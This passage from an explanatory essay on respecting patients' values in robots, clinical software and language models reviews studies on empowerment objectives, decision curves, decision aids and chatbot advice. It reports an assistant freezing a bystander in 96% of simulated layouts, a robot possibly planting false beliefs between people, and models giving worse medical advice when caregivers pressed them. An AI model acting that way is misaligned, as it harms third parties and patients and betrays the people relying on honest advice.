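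Counting attainable goals avoids this error if the list contains the right goals. But Heitzig and Potham's formula gives all goals equal weight, so being able to reach the linen cupboard counts as much as being able to reach a husband's room. A woman who wants only to sit with her husband could lose that option, gain two others and score higher. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot could gradually learn which goals a person is likely to have and give those more weight, but that would bring back some of the guesswork the approach was meant to avoid.

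Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any measure they study is a safe objective by itself. They also propose monitoring how often people get what they are trying to get, compared with chance, which a care home could do without a robot. If residents choose among four activities and get their choice 80% of the time, against 25% by chance, their choices clearly affect what they do.

Heitzig and Potham allow for a person's mistakes, but a robot that overestimates her confusion would restrict her too much. If it set her β at 1 when the true value was 2, it would offer her about two options instead of six. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot using maximum likelihood, a standard method for learning a person's values, would take the same actions even if it misjudged how reliably she chooses. Their proof assumes that her errors follow a simple random pattern, which confusion in dementia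 may not.

### Empowering one person at another's expense

Helping one person can take options away from someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on small grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained one assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and another to infer and serve the user's goal. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less, with 100 layouts for each set of abilities:

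| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues' definition counts any loss, however small. A rate near half could therefore mean that the assistant helped bystanders about as often as it harmed them. The 96% rate is much harder to explain this way. Yang and colleagues suspect that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal and used freezing to stop them. The empowerment assistant already modeled the bystander as moving at random, so it had less reason to use freezing.

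In some cases, the assistant harmed the bystander without interfering. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box in place because the user never needed to go there. In another, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the session. In a care home, a robot might similarly clear a corridor for one resident by parking a cart outside another's door.

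Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the user-only assistant had harmed the bystander, the new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Heitzig and Potham's formula also includes everyone and protects the least powerful more than a simple sum does, but they have not tested it with several people. They warn that their robot might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped those people reach more goals.

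Heitzig and Potham suggest using power as a limit instead, so that a robot could help its user only in ways that do not reduce the group's power in the long run. This would cap lost freedom, whereas the usual method caps risk, but it has a similar weakness. If a patient is dying and her options shrink whatever the robot does, there may be no action that satisfies the limit.

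## Decision support that responds to a patient's values

A robot can preserve a person's options without asking what she wants, but a doctor recommending a treatment can usually ask. The patient's answer matters only if it can change the recommendation. Designing software to rank treatments by a single outcome repeats the mistake of designing a fall alarm without considering confinement, although the harm to the patient comes more from side effects and hospital visits than from lost movement.

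### Watson for Oncology

IBM marketed Watson for Oncology as a tool to help doctors choose cancer treatments. The software took details such as age, tumour stage and test results from a patient's record, and the doctor checked them. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained the software, which also drew on more than 300 journals and 200 textbooks. It produced a ranked list with recommended treatments in green, treatments to consider in amber and treatments it did not recommend in red.

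McDougall (2019) objected in *Computer knows best?* that the ranking served one value, a longer life, which the patient had not chosen. People with terminal cancer may differ over whether they want more chemotherapy or comfort. The ranking was also based on figures for disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer returning. This time can increase without the patient living any longer, so the ranking might not suit even someone who cares only about living as long as possible.

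Suppose an intensive treatment gives a patient 14 months of life, 5 of them with severe side effects, and a gentler one gives her 11 months, with severe side effects in only 1. Ranking by survival alone counts every month equally, so it puts the intensive treatment first for everyone. But that treatment gives her one fewer good month and four more with severe side effects, so it is better for her only if a bad month is worth more than a quarter of a good one.

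McDougall argued that a patient's values should determine how treatments are ranked, even though a doctor and patient could still discuss those values after seeing the list. She also feared that people would take the top treatment for the correct answer and not notice that the ranking depended on a value judgment. She called for "value-flexible" software that could rank treatments by each patient's goals and prompt doctors to ask about them.

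### Advice, textbooks and second opinions

Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, argues that doctors have no duty to tell patients when they use such software. Part of his case answers McDougall's worry. Like the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, he stresses that the software only advises. He considers the threat to the patient's autonomy negligible if the doctor knows which values the software contains and discusses the options responsibly. Debrabander and Mertes (2021) revisit the dispute between Di Nucci and McDougall in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*.

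He adds that other sources of advice contain value judgments too. DreaMed Advisor Pro recommends insulin doses to control blood sugar, but pursuing that control can push blood sugar dangerously low, a risk some patients would rather avoid. A textbook with the same advice would contain the same value judgment. Doctors also differ in how likely an illness must be before they diagnose it, and nobody expects them to tell patients which textbook influenced them.

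Hatherley is right that replacing the software with a textbook would not remove the value judgment, but that could just as easily be a reason to worry about both. His reassurance also depends on the doctor knowing which values the software contains, and a ranked list does not make them obvious. Variation between doctors gives patients some protection, because a patient who dislikes one doctor's advice can ask another. But if both doctors use the same software, their advice may contain the same value judgment.

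### Decision curve analysis

Researchers can take differences in values into account when they evaluate a prediction model. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, measures how useful a model is to people with different decision thresholds. A threshold of 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19, so someone with that threshold considers one missed case as bad as 19 needless treatments. The measure of usefulness is net benefit:

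$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Here n is the number of patients and t is the threshold. True positives are patients the model selects for treatment who would otherwise suffer the harm, and false positives are patients it selects needlessly. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares t/(1 − t) to an exchange rate. It converts needless treatments into the same units as cases found, just as a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars has to convert one currency before working out the profit.

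Take 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will suffer the harm if nobody treats them. The model selects everyone whose estimated risk is above the threshold, so a higher threshold selects fewer people:

| Threshold | True positives | False positives | Net benefit of using the model | Net benefit of treating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 300 | 0.064 | 0.053 |
| 20% | 60 | 120 | 0.030 | −0.125 |

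Treating nobody always has a net benefit of zero. At a threshold of 5%, using the model spares 600 people a needless treatment compared with treating everyone, but misses 20 who needed it. Those 20 count as much as 380 needless treatments, so the model's net advantage is 220 needless treatments avoided. At 20%, a missed case is only four times as bad as a needless treatment, and treating everyone is worse than treating nobody.

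If two patients each have an estimated risk of 12%, the one with a threshold of 5% should accept treatment and the one with a threshold of 20% should decline it. The right choice differs only because the second patient dislikes the treatment more.

A hospital that ignores this difference can lose most of the model's value. Suppose it treats everyone above 5%, including patients whose own threshold is 20%. By their values, the net benefit is 0.08 − 0.3 × 0.25, or 0.005, a sixth of the 0.030 they would get from a cut-off of 20%. If the hospital instead uses 20% for patients whose threshold is 5%, their net benefit drops from 0.064 to 0.054, barely better than treating everyone.

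Vickers and colleagues use prostate biopsy as their main example. A man with school-age children may want a biopsy at a low risk of aggressive cancer, while an older man who dislikes invasive procedures may want one only at a higher risk. Vickers and colleagues plot net benefit for thresholds up to 20%, because they consider it unreasonable to require a higher risk than that before accepting a biopsy. That limit is a value judgment, and a man with capacity may refuse a biopsy at any risk. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which concerns screening for opioid misuse, uses thresholds from 5% to 50%. At 50%, a needless intervention counts as much as a missed case.

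Net benefit can also reveal errors that a common measure of accuracy misses because it depends only on how patients are ranked. If a faulty program divided every man's risk of cancer by ten, it would still rank the men in the same order, so that measure would not change. But a doctor would tell a man with a 40% risk that his risk was 4%, and the man might well decline a biopsy he would otherwise have wanted.

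Decision curves help researchers decide whether a model is worth using across a range of preferences, but Vickers and colleagues caution against using the curves directly in the clinic. Someone still has to find out what the individual patient prefers.

### How language models respond to stated preferences

Large language models accept preferences in ordinary words, so they might seem to be the flexible software McDougall wanted. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested four models on two short cases based on the records of patients with Medicaid, US public insurance mainly for people on low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

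Each model received each case 13 times, once with no stated preference and 12 times with a sentence from the patient, such as a wish for the safest option even if it might help less. That made 104 trials. The models rated their own recommendations from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). For eight of the 12 preferences, Basu had predicted whether the rating should rise or fall:

| Model | Average rating with no stated preference | Average shift, in points | Shifts in the predicted direction |
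|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 |

All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but three of them often did not change the recommendation in the predicted way. Basu describes the shifts as 3% to 7% of the largest possible shift. On a scale with a range of four points, they are 13% to 27%, so the paper seems to have divided by four twice.

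The perfect rate of acknowledgement means little because the instructions told the models to integrate any stated preferences explicitly, and the answer form included a true-or-false field for whether they had acknowledged them. DeepSeek-R1 changed its recommendations the most, yet it was the only model that sometimes reported no influence from the patient's values. A doctor therefore cannot tell from such statements how much a preference affected the advice.

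The size of the shifts is harder to judge because nobody established how large they should have been. Someone with chest discomfort may need the same tests whatever her attitude to risk. Claude and Gemini also started at 2, so they could become more conservative by only one point. If they stayed at 2 for a cautious patient, this counted as a failure to respond, although the advice may already have suited her. Two cases and one run of each combination are also too few to establish which model is generally most responsive.

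The differences between the models' starting points may matter more. In the chest discomfort case, GPT-5.2 started at 4 and both Claude and Gemini at 2, a gap larger than the average shift any model made in response to a patient. If the ratings are comparable, a hospital's choice of model could affect the advice more than what the patient says she wants. The RAISE Symposium, a meeting on the use of AI in health care, has proposed "Values In the Model" labels that would disclose such tendencies. These labels could give doctors the knowledge that Hatherley's reassurance depends on.

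Basu tried six remedies on GPT-5.2, using only the chest discomfort case. Making the model score each treatment on several criteria raised the number of shifts in the predicted direction from four of eight to five, and the average shift from 0.7 to 0.9 points. Making it report its default values before recommending anything had the same effect. Giving it examples, or asking what it would recommend to a patient with opposite values, produced larger shifts, but no more of them were in the predicted direction. Making it list the patient's values first slightly reduced the shifts.

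Adding a second model as an ethics auditor made no difference, and could not have, because the auditor's comments never went back to the first model. None of the improvements was statistically significant, so the study did not show that any remedy works.

### When the user is not the patient

A model can also respond too readily to what someone wants. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of good advice. They built 450 cases from clinical guidance, 150 each about older people, children and animals. A simulated caregiver asked a language model playing a doctor or vet for advice over up to five exchanges. In some conversations, the caregiver kept asking for an option that was worse for the patient.

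Such requests raised the rate of inappropriate advice by 10 to 51 percentage points, depending on the model, among cases that the model handled well when the caregiver expressed no preference. Claude Sonnet 5 had one of the largest increases, from 19% to 70%. It gave inappropriate advice in only 7% of first responses, but in 42% after one follow-up message. In one conversation, it offered an unnecessary acid-suppressing drug for a baby's ordinary spit-up while still objecting to the drug.

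These figures may overstate the problem. Another language model judged the advice. Two medical trainees who reviewed a small sample also found more inappropriate advice under pressure, but they put the increase at 17 to 20 percentage points, compared with 47 by the model's judgment. The simulated caregivers also kept pressing for what they wanted, while real ones might drop the request once someone explained the danger.

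Mishra and colleagues then tested the models on 112 cases about older people who could plausibly have asked for advice themselves. Inappropriate advice rose by 35 percentage points when the patient asked for the worse option and by 33 when an adult child did, a difference that chance could easily explain. When the caregiver pressed for the worse option, the models asked about the patient's preferences or recommended checking them in only 13% of the responses that first gave inappropriate advice, and in 18% of final responses where the advice had stayed appropriate.

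An assistant that follows the wishes of whoever is typing can fail to respect the patient, because they may be different people who want different things. Suppose a man has a 12% risk of some harm and would accept treatment only above 20%, but his son would want it for him above 5%. If the assistant uses the son's threshold, it will recommend a treatment the father would refuse. The son's preference may be sincere, but his father would have to live with the side effects.

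Under the American Medical Association's guidance, people who decide for someone else should follow the patient's known wishes or best interests, not just their own preferences. An assistant helping a son with a decision about his father's treatment could start by asking what the father has said about it and whether he can take part in the conversation. If the father can decide for himself, the son's wishes do not settle the matter. For a young child or an animal, the assistant has to consider the patient's interests.

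The study counts advice as inappropriate if it puts the patient at a meaningful clinical disadvantage. This standard is limited when the patient herself is asking, because an adult with capacity may accept such a disadvantage for reasons of her own. A model that ignored everyone's preferences could do well on this test but would fail Basu's, while a model that adjusted to every stated preference could do the opposite.

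A good assistant would need to distinguish a patient's values from her factual claims. If she would rather have a shorter life with fewer side effects, that is for her to decide. If she believes that a useless drug will cure her, the assistant should correct her however often she repeats it. She may still refuse the treatment it recommends, but with accurate information.

Mishra and colleagues told the models to put appropriate care for the patient first while acknowledging the caregiver's wishes. In children's cases where the caregiver argued for the worse option, the rate of inappropriate advice fell from 57% to 42% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40% to 32% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Qwen 3 8B, a much weaker model, it fell only from 81% to 77%.

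### Tools that ask before they recommend

Patient decision aids are leaflets, websites or programs that describe the options and help people work out what matters to them. They do not need AI. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review published by the medical evidence organization Cochrane, covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants. People who used an aid were 1.75 times as likely as those with usual care to make an informed choice that matched their values (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 2.13). They were also less likely to leave the decision to the clinician.

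The aids did not reduce regret. The average difference was about one point on a 100-point scale, and chance could explain it. Someone can make the choice that suits her best and still regret it after a complication, so this result does not mean the aids failed. Using an aid during the appointment made it a minute and a half longer on average, which is little extra time for a decision with lasting effects.

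Some methods of asking seem to work better than others. Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, reviewed randomized trials of 43 methods that had people work through what mattered to them, for example on a worksheet or website. Compared with no such exercise, or with encouraging people to think about their values, these methods reduced the share of people whose choices conflicted with their values by 4 percentage points. The best results came from multicriteria decision analysis, in which people rate how much each outcome matters and a calculation shows which option best fits their ratings.

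For example, someone with a painful knee might divide ten points of importance between pain relief (5), a quick recovery (3) and avoiding complications (2). If surgery scores 9, 2 and 3 on these and exercise scores 5, 8 and 9, the weighted totals are 57 for surgery and 67 for exercise. If she cares much more about pain and divides the points 8, 1 and 1, surgery ranks higher, with 77 to 57. The medical facts are the same in both calculations, so the ranking changes only because her values do, as McDougall wanted.

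Part of this method's advantage may arise because people are likely to choose an option that a tool has just matched to their ratings. The method does seem to make some people reconsider. *The development and utility of a multicriteria patient decision aid* describes an online tool for people with arthritis of the hip or knee. Of the 180 people who completed the longer version, 38% said it had changed their mind. They had volunteered to use it, though, and there was no comparison group.

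### An AI-enabled aid for knee replacement

Two randomized trials at a clinic in Austin, Texas, tested a decision aid that did use AI. A model trained on the records of more than 700,000 knee replacement patients estimated each patient's chances of improvement and complications. Patients used ordinary rating scales to indicate how much lasting pain relief they wanted, whether they were ready to take time off to recover and how much surgical risk they would accept. Each patient then discussed the estimates and preferences with the surgeon, along with the educational material that the comparison group also received.

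Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues (2021) studied 129 patients in *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material*. Those who used the full aid rated the decision process 69 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who received only the educational material. The trial did not measure regret.

The later trial, reported by Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues (2025) in *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, found less regret among patients who used the aid. Among the 201 patients analysed, regret after six to nine months averaged 18.2 with the aid and 27.2 without it, a difference of 9 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). There was no clear difference at three months. Patients who used the aid also received the treatment they had chosen more often (91%, against 76%).

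There are good reasons to doubt that the aid reduced regret this much. The two surgeons knew which patients had used it, and one of them had helped develop it, though he had no personal financial interest in it. Knee function after six to nine months was also about 22 points better on a 100-point scale in the group with the aid, whereas the earlier trial had found a benefit of only 5 points. Additional operations cannot explain a 22-point difference, because only about 10 percentage points more patients had surgery, and each extra operation would have had to improve the score by more than 200 points. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that patients who used the aid may have been more engaged and kept to their treatment better. People whose knees feel better are likely to have fewer regrets, so the better knee function may account for some of the difference in regret.

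Neither trial can show what the AI contributed, because the comparison group in each received neither the predictions nor the questions about preferences. A third group that received only the questions would have separated the effect of the predictions from that of the questions.

In both trials, patients who used the aid had surgery more often, at 23% against 12% in the first and 25% against 15% in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant, but simply adding the trials together gives 24% against 14%, which is harder to attribute to chance. Some patients may have realized that surgery suited them. But the aid could also have made surgery look more attractive than it should. Its AI had learned only from people who had the operation, so it could give patients a personal forecast for surgery but only general information about exercise and other treatments.

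A tool can influence people's choices even if it only asks about their values. *Anticipated regret in shared decision-making* describes an experiment in which 184 people chose between a lumpectomy, which removes a breast tumour and some surrounding tissue, and a mastectomy, which removes the whole breast. With a standard decision aid, 77% chose lumpectomy, compared with 91% with a version that also drew attention to possible regret. The second version may have helped some people consider something important that they would otherwise have missed, but a designer could use the same method to steer people towards the option a hospital prefers.

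The Cochrane trials mostly concerned treatments and screening tests, but nurses could use a similar approach for everyday restrictions. A nurse could ask the 82-year-old on the ward how many days in bed she would accept to avoid one injurious fall, and explain that confinement lowers her risk only slightly. If she finds that question too abstract, the nurse could ask whether she is bothered more by the thought of falling or by having to wait for someone each time she needs the toilet. Staff would then use the number to start a conversation about her care rather than to settle it, as in the team reviews that follow a high STORM score.
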